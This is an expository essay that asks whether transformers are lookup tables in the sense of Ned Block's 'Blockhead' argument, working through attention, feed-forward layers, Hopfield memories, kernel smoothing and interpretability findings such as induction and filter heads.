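# Attention and feed-forward layers as key-value memories, and whether transformers are lookup machines

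## Block's table machine and how a transformer is built

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Engineers borrowed many of the names for its parts, such as queries, keys, values and cache, from computer memory. These names add to the suspicion that a language model is essentially an enormous lookup table. A lookup table is a stored list of input-output pairs, and a machine uses it by finding the input and returning the output paired with it.

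In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that only looks up replies in a list. He argued that it could converse as well as a person and still have no intelligence. If a transformer is such a machine, his conclusion may apply to it too. If it isn't, we would like to know which of its parts make the difference.

### A machine that looks up its replies

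Block was attacking a family of definitions of intelligence that go back to Alan Turing. In Turing's test of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block thought the judge was a weak point. ELIZA, a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", had fooled many people in short conversations. An expert might make the opposite mistake and fail an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. So before attacking the definition, Block revised it to say that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning minds.

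In Block's counterexample, the test lasts an hour. Typing speed and the number of keys on a keyboard are limited, so there are finitely many strings that anyone could type in that time. A team of programmers goes through all of them and records on tape those that read as a conversation in which at least the second party makes sense. The standard is loose enough that nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge opens by asking for it.

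The judge now types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random, and prints its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. The machine never runs out of matching strings, because the programmers kept every sensible one.

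Block also gave a tree version, which he worked out more fully in a 1995 chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. The programmers list everything the judge could type first and write exactly one reply to each. Below each reply they list everything the judge could type next, again with one reply apiece, and so on. A conversation is a path from the top of the tree to the bottom. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers imagine a specific person, Block's Aunt Bubbles, whose strange nephew has put her in front of a teletype. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the stored reply might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge then types a line of alternating x's and y's, the next reply might be that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

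The two versions differ slightly. The tree stores each shared opening once, while the tape repeats it in every string that starts that way, and the tree always gives the same reply to the same conversation. Block thought the tree was no more intelligent than the tape. He put the number of strings at around 10^1500. When critics called the machine impossible, he replied that his argument depends only on its being logically possible. The machine later became known as Blockhead, a name Block traces to a 1993 publication by the philosopher Frank Jackson.

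### Why Block denies it intelligence

Psychologism, the thesis in Block's title, holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. So one system could be intelligent and another not, even if both did the same things and would do the same things in other circumstances. Blockhead is meant to prove this, since Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" even though it has the capacity that the repaired definition requires.

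Block first argues that the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, someone thought of that pun as a continuation of that exact conversation, and the team might say, "Jones thought of that pun". He compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies that are not its own. But a radio carries the question to the person who answers it, whereas Blockhead's programmers never see what the judge types, so whatever they contribute has to be on the tape beforehand. Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. His games are brilliant but give no evidence of his own ability.

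One objection is that this argument would deny intelligence to every machine, since somebody designs every machine. Block replies that a designer could give a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and that what the machine then did with them would be its own achievement, much as a child's intelligence is the child's own even when the parents worked hard at it.

But in a footnote, Block considers an identical machine that comes into existence by cosmic accident, without any programmers, and he calls it just as unintelligent. His reason is that Blockhead's processing is "of the most elementary sort" and lacks what he calls "richness". He suggests that richness may have to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but admits that he cannot say much more about it. He thinks he doesn't have to, because one could reject a definition of life that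 implied paper clips are alive without having a theory of life.

That is a fair defence against the behaviourist, whose definition fails if there is a single counterexample. It helps much less with a new machine that nobody would class with paper clips. Psychologism also doesn't require an intelligent machine to work as people do. Block imagines Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they think. His thesis rules out only one way of producing conversation, but he doubts that avoiding a table is enough to make a machine intelligent. A computer that predicted a person's every reply by calculating the motions of the particles in that person's body would store no conversations. Block says it is "arguably" unintelligent too, though he concedes that he has only sketched the case. So showing that a transformer is not a lookup table would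 remove one argument against its intelligence without providing an argument for it.

### Four marks of a table

Four features in the description of Blockhead seem to make it a table, and we need to know them to compare a real system with Blockhead.

1. Its answers are stored in advance. The programmers finish before the judge sits down, and the machine only selects.
2. Its addressing is exact. The machine matches the judge's remark character by character, typing errors included. A misspelt question is a separate question with its own entry, and it makes no difference how much two questions resemble each other.
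3. Its entries are independent of one another. A vandal could replace one reply with gibberish, and every conversation that avoided that spot would run just as before.
4. Its size grows with the number of inputs it covers. Sharing openings in a tree saves some tape, but each new thing the judge could say still needs its own reply.

These working tests are based on Block's description, but he did not list them himself. They are meant to be applied to a transformer one part at a time. A reader who thinks something else is essential to a table could reasonably choose others.

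A pocket calculator lacks these marks of a lookup table. A table of every addition of two numbers of up to eight digits would need 10^16 entries. The calculator stores none of them. It has a circuit that adds digits and carries, and a fault in that circuit would spoil a vast number of sums at once. A system can also have some of the marks without the others. For example, a memory might hold its answers in advance but accept an approximate address, or have entries so entangled that nobody could change one alone. Whether such a system is a lookup table may have no single answer.

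### From text to vectors

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The set of all possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. V4-Pro, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (DeepSeek-AI 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*).

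Each token has a number, which picks out one row of a big grid called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers in V4-Pro, and it represents the token as it enters the network. This first step is a lookup table by all four marks: the rows exist beforehand, the token's number is an exact address, changing one row doesn't affect the others, and a bigger vocabulary needs a bigger grid. But the table covers only single tokens, while Blockhead's covers conversations. Everything a transformer does with a conversation happens after this step.

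### The residual stream and the two kinds of layer

The network keeps one running vector for each token position. Researchers call it the residual stream, and the standard description of it comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. In the plain textbook design the final vector at a position is therefore a sum:

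$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + (a_1 + f_1) + (a_2 + f_2) + \dots + (a_L + f_L)$$

Here x₀ is the token's embedding, a₁ is what the first attention layer added, f₁ is what the first feed-forward layer added, and so on through L pairs of layers (61 in V4-Pro). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is therefore the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate, across layers and positions.

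The sum lets researchers study the parts one by one, because each term makes its own measurable contribution to the output. But unlike the entries in Blockhead's table, the terms are not independent. The second feed-forward layer computes f₂ from the total of everything before it, so a change to a₁ will usually change f₂ and all the later terms as well.

Attention layers move information between positions. For example, the vector for the word "it" starts out the same in every sentence, so it needs information from other words about what "it" refers to. An attention layer compares a vector made from the current position (the query) with vectors made from that position and each earlier one (the keys). Each of these positions also has a third vector (the value), and the current position receives an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Each attention layer contains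 several of these mechanisms, called heads, which work in parallel and make queries, keys and values in their own way. V4-Pro has 128 query heads in a layer.

Feed-forward layers process each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the layer as two grids of learned numbers with a simple non-linear step between them. The first grid tests the incoming vector for many patterns, one for each hidden unit, or neuron. The second grid holds an output vector for each neuron, and the layer adds up these vectors in proportion to how strongly their neurons respond. Attention has usually brought in material from elsewhere in the text before a feed-forward layer runs, so the pattern a neuron detects can concern much more than the current token.

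Current models are more complicated than this. V4-Pro divides each feed-forward layer into 384 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", plus one that always runs. It uses only six of the 384 for any one token, so just 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion learned numbers are active at a time. In the first three of these layers, a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's number alone. This is exact addressing again, but it fetches sub-networks to run instead of an answer. DeepSeek also made the residual stream four times as wide and let the network remix it between layers, so the plain sum above is only approximately right for V4-Pro.

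Attention has changed more. V4-Pro compresses the keys and values of several tokens into one before most comparisons. In Kimi K3, another large Chinese model from 2026, 69 of the 93 layers summarise the earlier text in a state of fixed size, and only 24 keep an index of the whole context, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The textbook design is still the right place to start, but a claim about "the transformer" may hold for only some of the layers in a given product.

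### From vectors to the next token

After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One run from input tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

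To write text, a program outside the network draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts another forward pass. A long answer takes thousands of passes. Blockhead's tape version also chooses at random, but only among strings that somebody put on the tape. It would have nothing to print if the conversation so far were missing, which Block rules out by stipulating that the tape is complete. A transformer computes probabilities, though possibly poor ones, for any sequence of tokens that fits into its input, including sequences that no one has ever written.

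### Where the numbers come from

Training, not a programmer, sets the network's learned numbers, or parameters. They start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. Training compares the network's prediction at each position in a text with the token that actually comes next. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it.

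DeepSeek trained V4-Pro this way on 33 trillion tokens, using up to 94.4 million tokens for each adjustment. Each adjustment changes parameters that the network also uses for other texts, rather than writing an entry for a single sentence.

Further training follows. For V4, DeepSeek made specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, improved them by reinforcement learning (which makes high-scoring outputs more likely), and then trained a single model to imitate the specialists on text that the single model had generated. The parameters then stay fixed while people use the model.

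So nobody at DeepSeek plays the part of Jones, but the people who wrote the training text might. Millière and Buckner, who contrast language models with Blockhead, point to lawsuits that document models reproducing long passages of copyrighted text word for word. Whether a particular reply is an echo, as Block complained, is therefore an empirical question. His complaint about elementary processing concerns the machinery itself, and three facts support comparing that machinery to a table.

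Like Blockhead, attention works by matching. Blockhead compares what the judge has typed with the beginnings of its strings, and an attention head compares a query with keys and passes on the corresponding values.

Feed-forward layers can be described in a similar way. Ferrando and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues with the view that each neuron is a stored key-value pair. On this view, the neuron's input weights are a key that detects a pattern, and its output weights are the value that the layer adds when the pattern is present. Here the keys and values are parameters, fixed before any conversation begins, like Blockhead's tape.

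Both machines also answer from the whole conversation. Blockhead finds its fourth sentence by searching for the first three together. A language model computes each new token from all the text before it. Chatbot programs ordinarily resend the full conversation with every request. They must do so with Anthropic's interface to the Claude models, for example, because it is stateless by default, according to the company's documentation.

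## How attention retrieves by content

Blockhead's matches are all or nothing. An attention head matches vectors by arithmetic, so a match can be better or worse. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each position in the text. The number d_k is the length of each query and key.

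### The formula, step by step

The head first multiplies the vector at each position by three learned grids of numbers, called projections, to make a query, a key and a value. In the original transformer, that vector had 512 numbers, and each of a layer's eight heads turned it into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The projections stay the same after training, but the head computes new queries, keys and values for every text. Training therefore determines which queries match which keys, and the query from a pronoun might match the key from a name even though the two words look nothing alike.

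The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

Attention then divides each dot product by √d_k. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_k. With 64 entries, a typical score would be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would slow learning. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size down to 1.

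Softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. To keep a language model from using later positions, the head sets their scores to minus infinity before softmax, which gives them a weight of zero.

Here is a small example with the query (2, 0) and three stored positions. The values are single numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| Key | Value | Dot product with the query | Divided by √2 | Weight |
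|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 10 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.77 |
| (1, 1) | 20 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
| (0, 2) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The output is about 13.2, a value that isn't stored anywhere, while the best match has the value 10. If we multiply the scores by ten, the second weight drops below one in a million and the output is 10 to four decimal places, which is an exact lookup for practical purposes. A model can learn to do this by making the numbers in its projections larger, so the same formula covers both fetching a single entry and averaging many.

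Even when scores are large, the key that matches the query may not get the most weight. If the query is (1, 1), identical to the second key, its dot product with each of the three keys is 2, so the weights are equal and the output is 23.3, the plain average. Multiplying the scores by ten doesn't change this. The dot product favours long keys, so a key identical to the query can score the same as other keys or even lower, whereas an identical entry in Blockhead's list always matches.

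The entries also affect one another's results. Changing the third value from 40 to 400 would raise the output for the query (2, 0) from 13.2 to 29.6, even though the third key is the worst match. If the scores were multiplied by ten, the same change would have no noticeable effect. So a head can come close to two properties of a table, exact addressing and independent entries, but only when one score is far higher than the rest.

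### Where the talk of memory came from

Engineers were describing this kind of mechanism as a memory before the transformer existed. In 2014, Jason Weston and colleagues built "memory networks", which stored pieces of text as vectors and picked the one with the largest dot product with the question. This was hard to train because a slight change in the parameters usually doesn't change which vector is picked, so gradient descent can't improve the choice. The training data therefore had to include labels for the sentences that contained the relevant facts.

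Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, got rid of those labels by replacing the hard choice with a softmax. Their network read little stories, for example one in which Sam picks up an apple in the kitchen, walks into the bedroom and drops it, and then answered questions such as where the apple is. It made two vectors from each sentence, m for matching and c for output, and one vector u from the question:

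$$p_i=\text{softmax}(u\cdot m_i),\qquad o=\sum_i p_i\,c_i$$

The network then added o to u and searched the memory again with the sum. Each search was a "hop". Finding the apple requires learning who had it and then where that person went, so a second hop should help. On questions that needed two facts, the error rate was 62% with one hop and 15.6% with two.

The older network, which made a hard choice, was still more accurate when it had its labels. With 1,000 training problems per task, its average error was 6.7%, against 12.6% for the soft version. In this line of work, the memory had to blend its entries so that gradient descent could train it without those labels.

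The transformer has close counterparts to all these parts. The vectors u, m and c correspond to its query, keys and values, and adding o to u resembles adding a layer's output to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues cite the 2015 network, and they use the phrase "memory keys and values" to describe what the decoder, which writes the output, reads from the encoder, which processes the input. They also went further than the memory networks by giving every position its own query, key and value in every layer.

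### Attention as an associative memory

Another line of neural network research leads to almost the same formula. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, the physicist John Hopfield (1982) described an associative memory, which recovers a whole item from any sufficiently large part of it. His example was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to recall the full reference, and an ideal memory would recall it even if "Wannier" were misspelled "Vannier".

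Hopfield's network consists of N units that are either on or off, and a memory is a pattern of ons and offs. Storing a pattern strengthens the connection between every two units that have the same state in it and weakens the connection between every two that differ. To recall a pattern, the units are set to a damaged version of it and then update one at a time, in random order. Each unit turns on if its weighted input from the others is positive and off if it is negative. No update can raise a quantity called the energy, so the network settles at a local minimum of the energy. If the network stores few enough patterns, they are at such minima.

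In simulations with 30 units and five patterns, Hopfield found that the network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time when up to five units started out wrong. But a network of N units could store only about 0.15N patterns before recall became poor. With 100 units and 15 patterns, the network recalled about half the patterns almost correctly, and the rest drifted to something quite different. All the patterns share the same connections, so adding too many makes them all irretrievable. A memory like this can store its answers in advance without having exact addresses or independent entries.

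Later researchers increased the capacity by changing the energy function. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, then extended the model from on-off patterns to vectors of ordinary numbers. If ξ is the current state and x₁ to x_N are the stored patterns, their energy is

$$E(\xi)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi}+\frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi+\text{constant}$$

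and the update that lowers it is

$$\xi_{\text{new}}=\sum_i p_i\,x_i,\qquad p_i=\text{softmax}(\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi)$$

β controls how heavily the update weights the best match. If we call ξ the query and the patterns keys, and set β to 1/√d_k, the update is the attention formula with the keys also serving as the values. Multiplying the result by another learned matrix makes the values distinct from the keys.

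Ramsauer and colleagues proved that this memory can store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In their worked case with 20 dimensions, the formula guarantees only about seven patterns. They also proved that a single update lands very close to a stored pattern if that pattern is well separated, meaning that its dot product with itself exceeds its dot product with any other pattern by a large margin. In the example above, the key (2, 0) has a margin of 4 − 2 = 2. The key (1, 1) has a margin of zero, which is why a query identical to it retrieved only an average.

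### How far the equivalence goes

The equivalence is exact for one update by one head, but it leaves out much of the transformer. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), a tutorial on Hopfield's model, notes that the basic Hopfield network has no counterpart to feed-forward layers, multiple heads or information about word order. It also notes that when the values differ from the keys, as they generally do, the head still performs a softmax lookup, but its output isn't necessarily a step down the energy function. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) derives attention as a step down an energy function, but its version requires the matrices that produce the output to reuse the query and key projections, whereas the standard transformer learns those matrices separately.

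A transformer also applies a stack of different layers once each, instead of repeating one update until the state settles. Running the same example as a Hopfield network, with the keys as the stored patterns, shows how much this can matter. The first update moves the state from (2, 0) to about (1.72, 0.28), which is still close to the first key, and the second moves it to (1.58, 0.42). Further updates bring it all the way to (1, 1), the average of the three keys, because the energy has only one minimum at this β. The settled state no longer shows which key the query matched best. With β ten times as large, the state would stay at (2, 0).

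Training can also produce attention that stops after one step. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) describes small transformers trained to clean up a noisy vector using other vectors in their input. The trained attention layer behaved like a single step of gradient descent on the energy of an associative memory, starting from the noisy vector.

Ramsauer and colleagues examined attention heads in BERT, a 2018 language model, and found that they mostly averaged over groups of positions instead of fetching single items. They counted how many positions it took to make up 90% of a head's attention. Many heads in the lower layers needed more than half of all positions. In the last layers, the typical number was between 1/32 and 1/8 of all positions, or 16 to 64 in a text of 512 tokens. Some heads, many of them in the middle layers, concentrated on fewer. BERT is old and small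 by current standards, so the proportions may be different in newer models.

### Finding what came next last time

The best-known case of a precise lookup in transformers is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if "Avada Kedavra" has already appeared in a Harry Potter text and "Avada" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Kedavra". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

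This takes two steps, which *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) describes in terms of associative memory. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies information from each position to the next, so the vector at "Kedavra" also records that "Avada" came just before it. In the second layer, the query from the new "Avada" matches the key made from that record, so attention goes to the position of "Kedavra". The value from that position carries "Kedavra" to the output. Because the head matches on "Avada" but returns "Kedavra", it depends on values that differ from the keys.

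The continuation doesn't have to be stored in the model beforehand. If a character's invented full name appeared a page ago, the same two steps will supply the surname when the first name appears again. In Wang and Sato's idealised version, the trained weights link each trigger token to the record marking it as the previous token, and the text supplies whatever followed. The entry is created while the model processes the text, unlike the entries in Blockhead's table.

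The induction head in the version that Wang and Sato favour doesn't activate if the input contains tokens unlike those in training. They also analyse a version that numbers positions from the start of the text. Its link to the previous token weakens in proportion to 1/t at position t, so it can miss patterns late in a long sequence. Encoding the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions removes this weakness.

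### Replacing the search with an address

An ordinary attention head scores the query against every stored key, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. Two designs from 2026 avoid this by turning keys into real addresses.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) keeps only the signs of the numbers in each query and key. A query retrieves the value of the most recent earlier position whose key has exactly the same signs, or zeros if there is none. Each head can therefore use a dictionary, a data structure that looks up values by key, while generating text. Each token requires one lookup and one insertion, and inserting a repeated key overwrites its old value. In the largest trained model, with 834 million parameters, the average head's dictionary held only about 18,000 entries after 256,000 tokens.

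Brösamle gave small models lists of random token pairs, followed by the first member of each pair in a new order, and tested whether they could supply the second. After training on lists of eight pairs, the exact-match models did almost perfectly on lists of 4,096. They had learned the induction mechanism, which was easy to see because each head linked to only one earlier position.

They were less successful at ordinary language. From 77 million parameters upwards, they performed only as well as softmax transformers with 55 to 57% as many parameters. About a tenth of the heads in the largest model never found a match. Brösamle thinks the training method is partly responsible. Exact matching provides no useful gradient, so training starts with a soft version and gradually makes the matching exact. We can't yet tell how much of the gap would remain with better training.

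*Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses the signs of a key's numbers to choose a memory cell. A key of (+0.9, −0.4, +0.7) has the signs +, −, +, which become 101, the binary number for 5, so the head adds the key's value to cell 5. A query with the same signs reads that cell and gets the average if it holds several values. With keys of 12 numbers, each head has 4,096 cells.

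Their test also used pairs, with new ones drawn for every trial so that the model couldn't have memorised them. Each trial presented the pairs, then 64 distractors, then eight questions. A one-layer model with direct access scored 1.000 at every size from 8 to 512 pairs, and its attention needed 1,694 arithmetic operations per generated token, however long the text was. Softmax attention also scored 1.000 throughout, but needed 2,137,344 operations at 512 pairs. Linear attention, which sums all the pairs into one fixed-size grid, fell to 0.340.

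The saving requires more memory. At 12 bits, a head reserves room for 131,072 numbers to hold at most 1,104 values, and at 24 bits it would need room for about 537 million. Training is also slower than with softmax attention. The models were tiny and the task artificial, so the result shows that a learned address can work, but not that it would work in a large language model.

Even these addresses differ from Blockhead's, because different vectors can share one. The vector (+0.2, −0.1, +3) has the same signs as Dennis and colleagues' example, so it would go to the same cell. Training could therefore give a word and its misspelling the same address, because the exact match comes after a learned step that determines which differences to ignore.

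A machine can use exact lookup without being a lookup table as a whole. Ordinary computers constantly fetch data from exact addresses and compute with what they fetch. Brösamle proved that exact-match transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate a word-RAM, a standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer with numbered memory cells.

Ordinary attention searches by content. It has no address that leads straight to an entry, and every key it scores has some influence on the result. On a task with one right answer per question, softmax attention was as accurate as direct access. But when Brösamle made the text ambiguous by pairing the same token with several different partners, the exact-match models predicted the most recent partner, while the softmax models spread their predictions over the alternatives.

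## Whether blending stored values is retrieval or computation

The small attention head in the example above held the values 10, 20 and 40 and returned about 13.2. Blockhead could never do this, since everything it prints is somewhere on its tape. Because nobody stored 13.2, one could conclude that attention stops being a lookup as soon as it blends two entries. Another interpretation is that the head read three entries at once, with different weights.

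### The case for each answer

One argument for retrieval is that the weights do very little to the values. They are all positive and add up to one, so they only set each value's share of the output. If the values lie between 10 and 40, so does the output, whatever the query. By contrast, a straight line through (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30) gives 40 at x = 4, but no weighted average of 10, 20 and 30 can exceed 30.

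Some heads also come close to selecting a single entry or accepting only exact matches. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes two heads in GPT-2 small (2019) that test whether a token has already appeared in the text. Their false-match rate was between 0 and 4%, even with 180 different tokens in the text. The BERT heads described earlier mostly average over groups of positions instead.

One argument for calling blending computation is that a head must make its queries, keys and values from the current text before it can retrieve anything. Another is that the average it returns is usually a vector that no position held before, and later layers process it like any other input.

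The blend can also be a better answer than any of the entries. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* found that, in its experiments, one blending step cleaned up noisy vectors better than exact retrieval of a stored vector did. For example, if the right answer is 10, 20 or 40, with probabilities equal to the head's weights (about 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05), the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the weighted average, 13.2, even though 13.2 is not one of the possible answers.

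### Attention as kernel smoothing

Statisticians were making estimates like this decades before the transformer. Suppose we know a function's output at some points and want to guess it at a new one. We could copy the output of the nearest known point, or average the outputs of several near ones. In 1964, E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed giving nearer points more weight:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\sum_i \frac{K(x_i,x)}{\sum_j K(x_j,x)}\,y_i$$

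The kernel K measures how similar two points are. If the known points are keys, their outputs are values, the new point is a query q, and K(k, q) is exp(q·k/√d_k), the kernel smoother is exactly the attention formula. In *Transformer Dissection*, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) described attention this way.

When all queries and keys have length one, the kernel is a bell curve, so a key's weight falls with its distance from the query. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* from the fact that half the squared distance between two such vectors equals one minus their dot product. The curve's width is the fourth root of d_k, or about 2.8 for keys of 64 numbers. This is wide compared with the distances involved, since two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart. The best possible match would get only 1.28 times the weight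 of the worst, so a head needs longer vectors to select sharply.

When vectors differ in length, the kernel no longer measures only closeness, which is why the query (1, 1) in the earlier example didn't favour its exact copy. The kernel also doesn't have to be symmetric. According to a theorem in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021), dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric kernel. So a pronoun's query can match a name's key without the name's query matching the pronoun's key.

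*Memory Mosaics* (2024) treats reading from an associative memory as estimating a conditional expectation, which is the average value to expect given the key. If only one stored pair fits the key, the expected value is that pair's value, and we would call this recall. If several pairs fit and their values differ, the same formula gives an estimate, without defining where recall ends and estimation begins.

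### Shalizi's complaint about names

In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) writes that he read the original transformer paper several times and could follow the mathematics, but didn't understand what "attention" was supposed to be doing until he recognised it as kernel smoothing. He calls the name "at best a joke" and an example of "wishful mnemonics".

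The computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced that phrase in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). A researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott's advice, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone is still convinced that the program understands.

Shalizi objects that human attention is selective, whereas a softmax gives some weight to every position, and that what people attend to depends on their current state, whereas the formula depends only on similarity. The first objection is right about softmax but not about all smoothers. Santos and colleagues tested versions that give poor matches a weight of exactly zero, and these were competitive at simple language modelling.

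The point about state is weaker, because a query comes from the vector at the current position. That vector may already reflect much of the preceding text, so similarity to the query can depend on what the model is doing. In January 2024, Shalizi added that he may have underestimated how well attention can refer from one part of a text to another. He does not intend the comparison to belittle the technology, and he points out that many able people worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like a modern language model.

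His charge against the word "attention" can easily be extended to "memory". If we call the stored pairs "examples" and the output an "estimate", the formula no longer suggests that anything was remembered. Conversely, *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (2025) rewrites the standard method for fitting a straight line in terms of queries, keys and values, though few people would call a fitted line a memory. Since both vocabularies fit the same formula, we need a test that doesn't depend on the names.

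### Reading between the rows of a sine table

Before pocket calculators, people looked up sines in printed tables. Suppose a table has a row for every whole degree and gives 0.5000 for 30° and 0.5150 for 31°. A reader who wants the sine of 30.3° adds 70% of the first entry to 30% of the second and gets 0.5045. This answer is correct to four decimal places, and it isn't in either row.

A table of sines with one row per degree is still a table when a reader interpolates between rows to find the sine of 13.2 degrees. The reader doesn't need to know what a sine is, because whoever compiled the table did the trigonometry. Linear interpolation between evenly spaced rows is a case of the Nadaraya-Watson formula, with a kernel that falls in a straight line from one to zero over one degree. So returning a blend that isn't among the stored values doesn't show that attention is more than a table.

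But this table already lacks two of Blockhead's four marks. Its addressing isn't exact, since 30.3° has no row of its own. Its size also doesn't grow with the number of questions, because 91 rows cover every angle from 0° to 90° with an interpolation error of less than 0.00004. This works because nearby angles have nearly equal sines. Blockhead's programmers couldn't save tape this way. "Can I eat it?" and "Can I heat it?" differ by one letter but may need opposite answers, and interpolating between two sentences usually produces nothing useful.

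Attention can do what the sine table does. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt makes a transformer approximate the Nadaraya-Watson estimate for a chosen set of examples, if the attention weights meet a certain condition. The prompt consists of vectors instead of words, and the transformer needs no training for the task.

Attention also has a learned measure of closeness, which the sine table lacks. A reader of the table judges closeness by distance in degrees, and classical kernel regression likewise uses a fixed geometric distance. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention learns what counts as similar from the answers it is trained to give. Training can therefore move "eat" and "heat" far apart and bring "car" and "automobile" together.

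Attention also computes new rows for each input, while a printed sine table stays the same for every problem. An attention query can encode a condition such as "an entry that ends in 7", which cannot be expressed as an angle to look up in a sine table.

### Queries that encode a condition

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, picks items from lists. One prompt listed a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, then told the model to find the fruit. At the end of such prompts, certain heads in the middle layers, which the researchers called filter heads, focused on the item that met the condition.

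To find out what these heads' queries contained, the researchers moved the queries between prompts. A source prompt might ask for the fruit in a list, while a destination prompt asked for the vehicle in a different list that also included a fruit. The researchers saved the queries from the end of the source prompt and used them to replace those at the end of the destination prompt. If the queries encode "is a fruit", the model should now name the fruit in the second list.

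They used 1,024 examples, all about types of object, to choose 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the model's total. Then, using examples the model normally got right, they measured how often the moved queries made the matching item the model's top choice from the list.

| Condition in the question | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
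| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhyme with a given word | 4% |

The same number of random or induction heads scored 0%. The queries also worked in other languages and in lists with a different layout. On the project's website, Sen Sharma and colleagues show filter heads focusing on the false statements in a text when the model is prompted to identify them.

The researchers tested whether the query contains a condition or just the earlier answer. If that answer was "plum", the query might match a peach only because peaches resemble plums. They therefore took queries from source prompts whose lists contained no correct answer, and 80% of the transfers still succeeded. They also added the query for one condition to the query for another. The sum of the "fruit" and "vehicle" queries, for example, should pick out an item that is either, and such sums worked in 65% of trials.

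In another test, they moved the query and also swapped the matching item's key with an unrelated item's key. The model then chose the unrelated item 78% of the time, so the information about what each item is comes from the keys. Prompting the model beforehand to recall people's nationalities raised its nationality score from 50% to 62.5%, presumably because more of the keys then contained the relevant fact.

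The model depends on these heads to pick items. When the researchers blocked them from reading the list, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%, while blocking random heads left it at 99.6%. Blocking the heads they had found for counting reduced accuracy on that task only to about 90%.

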